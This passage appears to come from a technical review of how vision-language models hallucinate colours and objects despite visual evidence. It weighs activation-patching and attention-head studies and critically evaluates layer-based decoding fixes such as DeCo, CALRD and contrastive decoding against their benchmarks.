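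The case for outvoting also relies on correlations across the seven smaller models. The final gap between the two colours' logits correlated strongly with a model's success rate (0.847), while the strength of the model's colour encoding did not (0.198). The first correlation is nearly true by definition, because a success is a case in which the final gap favours the colour in the picture. The second measures encoding strength as a distance, but the models' hidden states differ greatly in scale, so the distances are a poor guide to which model sees colours better. The average distance was 178.6 in DeepSeek-Janus and 3.8 in LLaVA-NeXT, yet the two models had similar success rates, 91% and 82%.

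### Copying one picture's hidden states into another run

To test for causation, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used activation patching on nine of the models, with 100 images each. They ran a model on the yellow banana, saved its hidden states at a layer near the crossover, and inserted them into a run on the blue banana. Replacing the hidden states at every position changed 60 to 84% of all outputs from the pictured colour to the usual one, while replacing only those at the last position changed 0 to 1%.

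The first result follows almost entirely from how a transformer works. Everything after layer $l$ depends on the image only through the hidden states at that layer, so if all of them come from the yellow banana, the next word must too:

$$\text{output}_{\text{patched}} = F_{l+1,\dots,L}\left(h_l^{\text{yellow}}\right) = \text{output}_{\text{yellow}}$$

Here $F$ stands for the remaining layers. The same replacement at any other layer would have had the same effect on that word. "Yellow" correctly describes the picture that supplied the inserted hidden states, so the change does not show that a language prior overrode visual evidence. The paper emphasises that no output changed from the usual colour to the unusual one, but this is unsurprising because the inserted states do not encode a blue banana.

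Replacing only the image positions had 97 to 101% of the effect of replacing all positions in the smaller LLaVA models and DeepSeek-Janus, 81% in InternVL2-8B, 70% in Qwen2-VL-7B and 100% in the three larger models. Replacing only the text positions changed at most 2% of outputs. The image positions therefore still hold the colour near the crossover, and later layers retrieve it from there. This is evidence against erasure in the first part of the network, but it does not show what happens in the last few layers.

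The researchers also tried to strengthen the visual evidence. They subtracted the average hidden state for ordinary pictures from the average for recoloured ones and added a multiple of the difference at every position. In InternVL2-8B this raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points at layer 3 and by 2.4 at layers 6 and 13, but had no effect at layer 19 and added only 0.3 points at layer 26. The paper treats layer 26 as the crossover in this experiment, although its average crossover elsewhere is about layer 21. A second method, which adjusts separate learned features of the hidden state, gained 3.8 points at layer 3, correcting 14 of 293 answers and making 3 correct ones wrong.

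The gains are small and are the best results from several layers and strengths, but their decline with depth still fits the patching results. The added vector is an average over many colours, so it cannot favour "blue" by itself. It can only make the model rely more on whatever unusual colour the picture shows, which requires later layers to still retrieve information from the image.

### When stored knowledge is the right answer

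Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, used the same recoloured pictures but varied the question. They showed the model a blue strawberry and asked either what colour "this strawberry here" is or what colour a strawberry "usually" is. The right answer to the second question is "red", so a late change from "blue" to "red" is correct for that question. These results therefore show how an override works, but not that overrides cause hallucinations.

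The researchers tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, two of PaliGemma 2, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B, all from 2024 and 2025. The models did much worse on the second question, giving the usual colour in only 17.7 to 55.7% of cases when the picture contradicted it. Most of their wrong answers gave the colour in the picture instead. The internal analysis used only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, which were 73 to 212 of the 467, depending on the model.

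They then swapped the output of one attention head at a time between the two runs, at the last position, and measured how much this shifted the answer. Most heads had almost no effect. Between 2.5% and 4.8% had a noticeably larger one, and these were mainly in the second half of the network. Most of them, about 2 to 4% of all heads, promoted the answer from their own run. To test whether the model needs them, they set the outputs of the promoting heads to zero.

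| Model | "Usually" answers changed | "Here" answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without these heads, the models mostly answered "blue" to both questions. This is strong evidence against erasure, because the models must still have had access to the pictured colour when they answered "red". Removing groups of feed-forward blocks had a similar but usually weaker effect, changing 11 to 74% of the "usually" answers where the researchers had identified blocks to remove.

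Outvoting describes only some of the heads. A few late heads directly raise or lower the logits of the competing colours, while others act earlier and control which information reaches the last position. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the identified heads gave about 20 percentage points less of their attention to the image when the question asked about an object's usual colour, so the answer "red" for a strawberry comes partly from reduced attention to the image.

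Lietzow and colleagues conclude that visual answers emerge by default and that stored knowledge has to override them. But the size of this asymmetry depends on how they chose the heads. Their main method compares two wordings, so it favours heads that respond to the word "usually". If removing those heads makes the model miss that word, its answer will revert to what the picture shows.

In a check, heads were chosen by changing the picture and keeping the wording fixed. Removing these heads from Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed 40.6% of its visual answers and only 1.4% of its knowledge-based ones, whereas knowledge-based answers had changed more in the main experiment. The same reversal appeared in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-NeXT, but in both PaliGemma models knowledge-based answers still changed more. Although visual answers were still harder to disrupt than knowledge-based answers had been in the main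 experiment, some clearly depend on a small set of heads too.

The original asymmetry also appeared with a different set of strange pictures, such as a snowplough clearing sand. Removing the promoting heads changed 38 to 59% of the knowledge-based answers and 4 to 14% of the visual ones. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the five models.

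### Why patching the last position worked in only one study

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that replacing the hidden state at the last position almost never changed the answer, but Lietzow and colleagues found that it often did. The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Lietzow and colleagues, main test | Lietzow and colleagues, check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two runs | Colour in the picture | Wording of the question | Colour in the picture |
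| Layers patched | One, near the crossover | Every layer | Every layer |
| Effect at the last position | 0 to 1% of answers change | Most of the effect builds up in a range starting at 52 to 76% depth | Most of the effect builds up in a range starting at 52 to 76% depth |

Depth is probably the main reason. When two prompts differ only in the picture, the last position is identical in both at the input, so patching it there changes nothing. After the final layer, it contains everything that determines the next word, so patching it transfers the whole answer. Patching the image positions has the opposite pattern, with a full effect at the input and none after the final layer. Somewhere in between, the information moves from the image positions to the last one.

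Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched mostly before this transfer, at layer 12 of 32 (38% depth) in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Lietzow and colleagues ran a check that also varied the picture, and patching the last position worked at later layers, so the method itself works in vision-language models.

The effect of copying also depends on how the two runs differ. In the main test on LLaVA-NeXT, copying the last position from the "here" run into the "usually" run changed half of the answers by layer 12, whereas the other study found almost no effect at that depth in LLaVA-1.5. The last position may already encode which question the user asked but not yet the colour, which the model can still retrieve from the image in later layers.

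Depth is a less complete explanation for Qwen2-VL-7B, which Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched at layer 18 of 28 (64%). At that layer in the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, copying the last position between the two questions already changed half of the answers. Patching one model at every layer with both kinds of difference would separate the effect of depth from the effect of the kind of difference.

The question's wording also determines whether a change is an error. If the picture shows a banana that isn't yellow, a model that answers "yellow" is wrong when the question is about that banana, but right to ignore the picture when the question is about bananas in general.

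### Attention heads with opposite effects

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, found some heads that favour each side of such a conflict in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B. For example, they showed the models a picture of a wolf howling at the sun and had them complete the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, the models preferred "moon". With pictures of this kind, LLaVA-NeXT favoured the commonsense completion in only 27% of cases.

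The researchers applied the output head to each component's output. In LLaVA-NeXT, attention blocks tended to favour the picture, most strongly in the last four layers. Feed-forward blocks tended to favour stored knowledge, most strongly in the last layer. This agrees with Guo and colleagues, who found that feed-forward blocks accounted for most of the difference between right and wrong answers in LLaVA-1.5.

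They then selected the 20 heads that most favoured the picture and the 20 that most favoured stored knowledge. The picture heads gave about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with 22% for the average head. Weakening their attention to the image while strengthening the other group's attention to the text raised the share of commonsense completions from 27% to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 18% to 83% in Gemma3. The opposite change lowered the share to 16% in LLaVA-NeXT. Changing 100 random heads had little effect in either model.

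These results fit outvoting well, because the visual evidence is still available to late heads and the answer depends on how strongly each group contributes. But they may not carry over to ordinary object hallucinations. When Ortu and colleagues suppressed the picture heads' attention to the image, accuracy on POPE did not change, so the model apparently does not need these heads to answer questions such as "Is there a car in the image?"

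Opposing heads also appear when the false information is in the prompt. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions with a false premise about the picture. It replaced each head's output with that head's output from a run on a neutral question, then scored the head by how much less the model favoured the false answer. Heads with positive scores drive the error, and those with negative scores counteract it.

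In every model, the driving heads had more total influence than the resisting heads, 1.51 times as much on average. The resistance was more concentrated, with the top five resisting heads accounting for 27.2% of it, while the top five driving heads accounted for 14.0% of the driving influence. Removing driving heads lowered the rate of errors about objects from 44.4% to 22.4% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and from 30.5% to 25.9% in the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Removing resisting heads raised the error rate in all five models.

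This is the most literal evidence for outvoting, because part of the network supports the correct answer while the model gives the wrong one. However, the wrong answer comes from the prompt, as with the false descriptions that Li, Cheng and colleagues studied, and need not come from a language prior.

Claims about individual heads need careful controls. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested 12 ways of finding heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that attend to relevant parts of an image. When they forced each method's 100 chosen heads to attend to a particular region, none of the 12 sets influenced the answer more reliably than random heads from the same layers. The random sets varied so much that a single one is a poor comparison. Blocking the heads from attending to the image showed clearer differences between the sets, and some were far more necessary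 than random heads.

By this standard, the removal experiments of Lietzow and colleagues and of Jiang, Wu and colleagues are more convincing than attention patterns alone. For comparison, Jiang, Wu and colleagues also removed five random sets of heads, each the same size as their selected set, and the error rate stayed almost unchanged. They drew the random heads from the whole network, though, so part of the difference could come from the choice of layers.

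### Components that support the wrong answer

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* suggests an explanation other than erasure or outvoting. It covers Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and two sizes of InternVL3. The researchers added enough noise to the visual tokens to reduce POPE accuracy to chance. They then restored one attention or feed-forward block at a time to its original output and measured how far this shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" towards the right answer.

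Restoring some blocks, which the paper calls the grounding pathway, helped more when the model had originally answered correctly. In those cases, restoring one of them moved the balance towards the right answer on average in all five models, but when the model had originally hallucinated, restoring the same blocks moved it towards the wrong answer. The paper concludes that language priors had redirected what these blocks encode, and that the visual evidence was neither missing nor weak.

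Part of this reversal comes from the method. Restoring a block makes the noisy run more like the original one, which in these cases produced a hallucination. The researchers had also selected the blocks for having a more positive effect in correct cases than in hallucinated ones. The reversal would therefore appear even if the blocks passed on the image faithfully and something in the picture itself favoured the wrong answer, as when a motorcycle leads a model to report a bicycle.

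Other blocks had more effect in hallucinated cases, and scaling down their outputs reduced hallucinations by 40 to 76%. In Qwen3-VL, the three strongest of these blocks are all in the last four of 36 layers, which fits the override view. But in Llama-3.2-Vision, the exception in the paper's readout analysis, the three strongest are between layers 7 and 19 of 40.

Much of the intervention's effect may be a greater tendency to answer "no". In Llama-3.2-Vision, false "yes" answers fell from 18.4% to 4.4%, but accuracy barely changed, from 84.8% to 84.6%. Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, so accuracy is the average of the share of present objects the model recognises and the share of absent ones it rejects. The share of present objects it recognised must therefore have fallen from about 88% to 74%. The same calculation gives a decline for all five models, ranging from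 2 points in LLaVA-1.6 to 14 in Llama-3.2-Vision and InternVL3-8B.

### Correct words among the final candidates

When a model hallucinates an object, words for objects that are in the picture may still rank high in its final probabilities. *Revisit What You See* examined 190 points at which Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) wrote a hallucinated object in a caption. At least one object that was in the picture was among the 50 most probable words in 63.2% of these cases, and among the top 500, or 0.33% of the vocabulary, in 95.8%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model retains the right visual information.

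The study does not report how often a real object reaches the top 500 without the image, so we can't conclude from the 95.8% figure that the image put it there. The 91% figure from Wang and colleagues also lacks a comparison.

The paper's own comparison with and without the image is less favourable. It uses the difference $\Delta$ described earlier, which measures how far the image shifts the balance towards objects that are present. The shift was clearly positive over all caption words, but at the 190 hallucinated words its median was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. On average, the image raised the leading real object's share of the probability given to object words from 30.3% to 32.0%, and the leading absent object's share from 35.2% to 36.4%.

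So when the error occurred, the image hardly favored the real objects over the absent ones. If strong visual evidence had been narrowly outvoted, $\Delta$ should still have been positive. The result fits better with evidence that was weak, lost or never retrieved. But $\Delta$ covers only the final layer, and the model may already have named some of the real objects in the caption, which would make it less likely to name them again.

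### The effect of scale

Larger models might resolve these conflicts better because they encode more visual information, or because they combine the evidence differently. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared two sizes of each of three models on the recoloured pictures. The table shows how often the pictured colour had a higher final logit than the usual one, and the average depth of the crossover.

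| Model | Pictured colour ahead | Crossover depth |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2, 8B to 26B | 58% to 87% | 66% to 37% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7B to 72B | 75% to 96% | 71% to 57% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B to 13B | 91% to 91% | 42% to 52% |

The paper concludes that larger models settle on the visual answer earlier and by wider margins, but in LLaVA-1.5 the crossover came later in the larger version and the success rate stayed the same. InternVL2 improved only on colour, and its success rate on the size questions fell from 76% to 74%.

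Even for colour, the rise from 58% to 87% probably exaggerates the improvement in InternVL2's answers. In the steering experiment, the 8-billion-parameter version answered 83.6% of held-out colour questions correctly before any intervention. The 58% figure compares the logits of two colour words at the last position of the prompt, where the model may be about to write another word, such as the "The" in "The banana is blue". In InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-NeXT, the pictured colour ranked between 69th and 559th at that position. The rate also depended on wording, falling to between 55% and 57% for the larger InternVL2 when the question began "Can you tell me" or "Describe".

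Lietzow and colleagues found that larger models can also be better at using stored knowledge when the question asks for it. When the picture showed an object in the wrong colour, correct answers about its usual colour rose from 17.7% to 55.7% between the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and from 32.4% to 44.6% between the two PaliGemma models. Along with the gains in InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL, this suggests that larger models may be better at choosing the source a question requires, without a general shift towards the image. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* tested one family at two sizes and found that scale made almost no difference on POPE's adversarial questions, where the image is the only proper source. Before any intervention, InternVL3-8B reported 15.6% of absent objects as present, and InternVL3-14B reported 15.5%.

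## Does restoring earlier predictions reduce hallucination?

Several groups have based decoding methods on the override view. These methods change how a model picks its next word without retraining it. If a correct word leads at layer 25 and loses at layer 32, mixing the earlier readout back into the final scores should sometimes make the model choose it. These methods lower hallucination rates on most of the models tested so far, but it is less clear that they do so by recovering visual evidence.

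### Adding an earlier layer's scores

Wang and colleagues designed DeCo after finding that correct words often lead between layers 20 and 28 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each new word, DeCo takes three steps:

1. Make a shortlist of the most probable words in the final distribution.
2. Find the layer from 20 to 28 at which any word on the shortlist reaches the highest probability.
3. Add a fraction of that layer's logits to the final logits.

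$$z_{\text{new}} = z_N + \alpha \cdot p_{\max} \cdot z_A$$

Here $z_N$ stands for the final logits, $z_A$ for the logits at the selected earlier layer, and $p_{\max}$ for the highest probability at that layer. The researchers set the strength $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.6. The factor $p_{\max}$ weakens the correction when no token has a high probability at the earlier layer.

In the blue umbrella example, the shortlist contains "green" and "blue". Suppose the highest probability in layers 20 to 28 is the 0.84 for "blue" at layer 20, where the logits of "blue" and "green" are 4 and 2. With $\alpha = 0.6$, DeCo multiplies these logits by about 0.506 and adds the results to the final logits of 6 and 7. "Blue" gets 8.03 and "green" 8.01, so "blue" wins by about 0.01. With $\alpha = 0.5$, "green" still wins, by 7.84 to 7.69.

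DeCo restores a word to first place only if $\alpha \cdot p_{\max}$ times its earlier lead exceeds its final deficit. Since $\alpha$ is at most 0.6, the earlier lead must be at least 1.7 times the deficit. DeCo therefore reverses small deficits but leaves most large ones in place. The formula also does not depend on whether a word is correct, so it would have strengthened "green" if "green" had peaked at layer 20.

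### Intervening only after a drop

Li, Cheng and colleagues had found that abrupt late shifts also accompany correct answers. Their method, CALRD (Conflict-Aware Layer Reference Decoding), is meant to act only when a confident prediction has lost support. It locates the transition layer $T$, where the readout changes most abruptly, and takes the top word there, $w^*$. The word's probability at that layer is its confidence, and its retention $\rho$ is the share of that probability left at the end:

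$$\rho = \min\left(1, \frac{p_N(w^*)}{p_T(w^*)}\right) \qquad \lambda = p_T(w^*)\,(1-\rho)$$

$$z_{\text{new}} = (1-\lambda)\, z_N + \lambda\, z_T$$

If layer 20 is the transition in the umbrella example, $w^*$ is "blue", with a confidence of 0.84 and a retention of 0.32, which gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.58. The mixed logits are then 4.85 for "blue" and 4.12 for "green", so "blue" scores higher by 0.73. If layer 28 were the transition, $\lambda$ would be 0.45 and "green" would still score higher by 0.09.

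The two signals amount to one. Multiplying out the formula gives

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; p_T(w^*) - p_N(w^*)\right)$$

which is simply the probability the word lost after the transition. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, this loss was typically large when the model followed a false description and small when it answered correctly. But the formula does not check whether the word that lost ground came from the image. If a model moves late from a strawberry's usual red to the blue in the picture, CALRD will push it back towards red.

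Li, Cheng and colleagues tested simpler versions of the method on LLaVA-1.6-7B, using their Conflict-VQA questions with false descriptions. Ordinary decoding scored 42.3% and the full method 49.5%. Removing the confidence term lowered the score to 47.3%, and removing retention lowered it to 45.1%. Replacing the detected transition with a fixed layer at 75% depth gave 45.9%, so about half of the gain did not depend on detecting the transition.

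### Smoothing hidden states and replacing words

DAMO works on hidden states instead of logits. It accumulates activations from layer to layer and uses the total to correct the hidden states of later layers, which should damp a sudden surge. Wang, Gu and colleagues took the idea from momentum in neural network training, where an optimiser follows a running average of recent steps so that one unusual step has little effect.

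Tang, You and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations via Inter-Layer Consistency Aggregation in Large Vision-Language Models*, proposed a related method called DCLA. At each layer it computes a weighted average of all earlier hidden states. If the current hidden state points in too different a direction from this average, DCLA blends the two:

$$\hat{h}_i = \alpha h_i + (1-\alpha) \sum_{j<i} w_j h_j$$

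For LLaVA-1.5-7B, $\alpha$ is 0.82, so the average contributes 18%. The weights $w_j$ shrink by a factor of $e$ with each step back, so the three preceding layers make up about 63%, 23% and 9% of that average. DCLA therefore mostly shrinks abrupt updates, much like the smoothing step that Du and colleagues used, and does not bring back a prediction from layer 20 at layer 31.

Lyu and colleagues' method, validated dominance correction, replaces whole words using the same block-by-block readouts as their analysis of the black apple. If the word the model is about to write never ranked first in any block, as with "red" in that picture, the method substitutes the word that ranked first most often. The substitute may not fit the picture or the sentence.

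These methods all move the output towards the predictions of earlier layers, while DoLa moves it away from them by subtracting an earlier readout. If late layers mainly suppress correct visual words, DoLa should increase hallucination wherever the other methods reduce it.

### Results on older and newer models

Wang and colleagues tested DeCo on four models from 2023. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word, DeCo reduced the share of captions containing a hallucinated object from 45.0% to 37.8% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 58.8% to 41.2% in InstructBLIP, from 31.8% to 27.0% in MiniGPT-4 and from 46.0% to 42.2% in Qwen-VL. With beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences at once, LLaVA-1.5 improved more, from 48.8% to 33.0%.

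The choice of layers mattered. Drawing on layers 1 to 16 had almost no effect, and drawing on layers 29 to 32 had little. Shifting the selected layer at random by up to five places raised LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 38.8% to 42.2%, but that test used only 200 images, so the difference is about seven captions.

Later papers often repeat the 37.8% figure without necessarily replicating it. Lyu and colleagues mark it as taken from earlier work. Li, Cheng and colleagues may also have copied their greedy caption results for InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, which match the original to the decimal, both with and without DeCo. They add original results for three newer models, but they also developed a competing method. The table shows the share of captions with a hallucinated object, again with greedy decoding.

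| Model | Ordinary | DeCo | CALRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B (2024) | 37.6% | 35.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 40.8% | 37.6% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 52.4% | 51.2% | 50.7% |

The captions describe 500 images, so DeCo's gain on Qwen3-VL corresponds to six captions and CALRD's to about eight. CALRD lowered Qwen3-VL's rate by 13 points with beam search, from 53.6% to 40.6%, but by only 0.6 points with random sampling. A method that reliably undid late overrides would probably not depend so heavily on the search procedure.

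On Conflict-VQA, the same group compared CALRD with DeCo and DoLa. The first four columns show the percentage of correct answers, and the last shows CALRD's gain as a share of the errors made under ordinary decoding.

| Model | Ordinary | DoLa | DeCo | CALRD | Errors removed by CALRD, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B (2023) | 39.61 | 32.72 | 41.31 | 44.12 | 7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 36.20 | 40.10 | 38.03 | 41.90 | 9% |
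| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 42.35 | 44.59 | 43.38 | 49.51 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.61 | 66.22 | 63.79 | 70.15 | 13% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.58 | 76.06 | 75.33 | 77.42 | 8% |

CALRD did best on every model, but it corrected fewer errors than its diagnosis would suggest. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, most of the analysed errors had shifted towards the text, but CALRD reduced the total number of errors by only 12%. DeCo slightly lowered accuracy on both Qwen models. The questions were meant to expose late overrides, yet DoLa, which subtracts an earlier readout, beat DeCo, which adds one, on four of the five models.

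CALRD's gains were larger on PhD-icc, a set of yes/no questions with misleading context. LLaVA-1.5 improved from 27.7% to 36.4%, but if each question counts separately, guessing would be expected to score 50%, so even random changes to the answers would raise its score. Random changes cannot explain the gains in Qwen2.5-VL, from 51.3% to 56.2%, or in Qwen3-VL, from 60.3% to 63.7%, because both models started above 50%.

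DAMO has done less well in other groups' tests. Tang and colleagues ran it on the perception part of MME, a set of yes/no questions about images scored out of 2,000. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 1,492 to 1,514 but lowered the scores of LLaVA-NeXT (1,519 to 1,472), LLaVA-1.5-13B (1,504 to 1,475) and mPLUG-Owl2 (1,460 to 1,403). *HalluRNN* (2025) lists a caption hallucination rate of 53.6% for LLaVA-1.5 with DAMO, which is within the range other studies report for the same model without any correction, although their settings differ.

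DCLA matched or beat ordinary decoding on all four of these models, but for LLaVA-1.5-13B the gain was less than one point out of 2,000. On Qwen3-VL-8B, DCLA raised the F1 score on POPE from 89.52 to 89.67 but lowered accuracy from 89.88% to 89.74%. The setup of the comparison with DAMO also favours DCLA, because Tang and colleagues chose DCLA's settings separately for each model but ran DAMO with its official settings. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the chosen values are those that scored best on POPE and MME, the same benchmarks used in the comparison.

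### Speed, repetition and lost detail

These methods need only one pass through the model per token, so most of them add little overhead. Wang and colleagues found that DeCo takes about 1.2 times as long as ordinary decoding. On LLaVA-1.5, CALRD took 19.8 milliseconds per token instead of 18.3 and needed 80 megabytes of extra memory.

The slowdown can be much larger on other models. The abstract of the DAMO paper describes the method as having "negligible efficiency overhead", and Tang and colleagues found that both DAMO and DCLA took 24% longer than ordinary decoding on LLaVA-1.5-7B. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, DAMO took 267% longer and DCLA took 135% longer. They attribute DCLA's slowness there to less optimised code. On Qwen3-VL-8B, DAMO took 113% longer and DCLA took 14% longer.

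DeCo suppressed hallucinations best with $\alpha$ near 0.6, but higher values led to odd captions that repeated words, which a repetition penalty can counteract. Wang and colleagues also report a slight loss of detail, which is clearest on AMBER. With greedy decoding, DeCo cut the hallucinated share of the objects LLaVA-1.5 mentioned from 8.2% to 6.6%, while the share of real objects that its captions covered fell from 48.9% to 47.5%. In relative terms, hallucination fell by about a fifth and coverage by 3%, so omitting more objects cannot explain the whole gain. The trade-off was worse with beam search, where the hallucinated share fell from 7.1% to 6.3% and coverage from 50.7% to 46.8%.

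A hallucination rate can be misleading on its own, as tests of validated dominance correction show. In LLaVA-1.5 captions of up to 128 tokens, Lyu and colleagues used the method to reduce the share of captions with a hallucination from 55.1% to 33.6%, while recall of real objects hardly changed (70.6% to 69.9%). One variant took replacement words only from the attention and feed-forward blocks, without also considering the readouts after whole layers. It lowered the hallucination rate further, to 26.2%, but recall fell to 44.6%. Limiting ordinary captions to 64 tokens lowered the rate almost as much, to 26.5%.

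### Gains that need no visual evidence

The most careful critiques are of contrastive decoding, a different family of methods. The best-known such method, Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD), runs the model a second time on a noisy copy of the image and subtracts the resulting logits from the original ones. The noisy run's logits should mostly reflect the language prior, so subtracting them should leave the visual evidence.

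Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that on POPE, visual contrastive decoding (VCD) mainly makes the model say "yes" more often. They compared VCD with a sham method that changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's random split. Because the correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions, the last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

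| Decoding | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | F1 | Absent objects reported as present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 85.5 | 2.1% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 88.2 | 7.8% |
| Sham rule | 89.6% | 44.2% | 89.0 | 4.6% |

VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy and F1, even though the model reported almost four times as many absent objects. The gain came entirely from recognising more of the objects that were present, which the model had too often failed to confirm. On adversarial questions from another dataset, VCD raised the share of "yes" answers from an already high 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

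Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) confirmed this inside the model in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They took readouts from every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B for 9,000 POPE questions and checked whether VCD's adjustment lowered "yes" more for hallucinated answers than for correct ones. The adjustment separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.523, barely better than chance. Adding the same number to the gap between "yes" and "no" on every question gave 86.86% accuracy, higher than greedy decoding (85.49%), VCD and two similar methods.

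Contrastive methods usually include a rule that excludes unlikely words, and researchers often compare them with random sampling. In captions, these two practices accounted for the apparent gains. Bendre and colleagues found hallucinations in 57.4% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with random sampling, 57.2% with VCD, 53.4% with the exclusion rule alone and 50.0% with greedy decoding. Replacing VCD's adjustment with random noise of matching size, while keeping the exclusion rule, gave 51.4%. Greedy decoding also did best on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B.

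Neither study tested DeCo, CALRD or the other methods that restore earlier predictions, so the results may not apply to them. DeCo and CALRD both improved captions under greedy decoding, which a switch from sampling to greedy decoding cannot explain, but such a switch may explain part of their gains under sampling. If the selected layer's logits equal the final ones, DeCo leaves the ranking of words unchanged, but with $\alpha = 0.6$ and a $p_{\max}$ of 0.84 it multiplies every logit gap between words by about 1.5. The probability of a word that leads its only rival by 1 logit then rises from 0.73 to 0.82, so the model samples the rival less often.

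On MM-Vet, a test of mixed skills such as reading text and arithmetic, much of DeCo's gain also seems to come from recovering what sampling had lost. With sampling, DeCo raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 23.6 to 27.9. Tang and colleagues report 31.5 for the same model with no correction when it always picks the most probable word, although the two groups may have graded answers differently. Lyu and colleagues also used sampling as their baseline, but their drop of more than 21 points in LLaVA-1.5 captions is much larger than the 7 points that Bendre and colleagues gained by switching to greedy decoding.

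The DeCo and CALRD papers report POPE results only as F1, so it remains unclear how much of their improvement comes from a general shift towards "yes" or "no". DeCo's largest gain, from 58.5 to 77.4 in MiniGPT-4, started below the 67 that a model would score by always answering "yes", so a shift towards "yes" could produce much of it. DeCo raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 by 4.5 points under greedy decoding, compared with 3.4 points for the sham rule in the table, though the two studies used different baselines.

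Reporting the share of "yes" answers would help settle this. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports it for its own method and finds that greedy decoding tends to be more confident in "yes" than in "no", the opposite of the bias Yin and colleagues saw in most of their tests. The direction evidently depends on the model and the questions, so a method that always shifts answers the same way will help in some tests and hurt in others. Yin and colleagues also ask researchers to report how many correct answers a method makes wrong, which a net score doesn't show.

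### Why a successful correction does not identify the cause

Even if DeCo passed all these controls, its success would not show where the error arose, because it acts after the error has occurred. Adding 2 logits to "blue" corrects the umbrella caption whether a late layer suppressed "blue" or the middle layers gathered too little evidence for it. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, boosting attention to the image in layers 5 to 18 reduced caption hallucinations more than DeCo did.

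Combining two readouts can help even if neither layer is better. Suppose the image supports a lead of 1 logit for "blue", and the readouts at layer 25 and the last layer each show this lead plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each readout alone picks the wrong word in 16% of cases, and their average does so in 8%. The benefit would be smaller in real models, because layers share most of their hidden state and their errors are far from independent. But there would still be a benefit even if late layers had no tendency to override the image.

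Methods with opposite effects on the late layers can also improve the same score. DeCo adds an earlier readout and DoLa subtracts one, yet both reduced caption hallucinations in InstructBLIP and raised POPE's F1 in all four models that Wang and colleagues tested. Something similar happens in text-only models. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that partly skips a late layer when that layer reverses the direction in which the readout was moving. On one version of TruthfulQA, this raised LLaMA-2-7B's score from 51.1% to 52.3%, and DoLa raised it to 53.2%. The newer LLaMA-3-8B scored 57.1% without either method, 58.8% with partial skipping and 56.4% with DoLa. A higher score therefore doesn't prove the theory behind a method. If it did, the LLaMA-2 results would show that late layers are the source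 of both the facts and the errors.

The DCLA results even suggest focusing on layers other than the last ones. Tang and colleagues applied their correction to fixed ranges of layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured the MME perception score, which was 1,492 without the correction.

| Layers corrected | MME perception score |
|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 1,517 |
| 1 to 24 | 1,511 |
| 1 to 28 | 1,515 |
| 1 to 32 | 1,404 |
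| Chosen separately for each input | 1,520 |

In Tang and colleagues' table, correcting only the first half of the network achieved almost the entire gain, and extending the correction to the last four layers seriously hurt performance. This pattern is consistent with the idea that smoothing the early layers helps somewhat and that the model needs its last layers. It fits less well with the paper's motivation for the method, which is that late surges override visual information.

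Methods based on other explanations of hallucination work about as well. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) attributes hallucination to training that forces visual features to align with language, and removes a component it calls the modality anchor. Removing it raised POPE scores by about one point in both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B and reduced hallucinations in captions.

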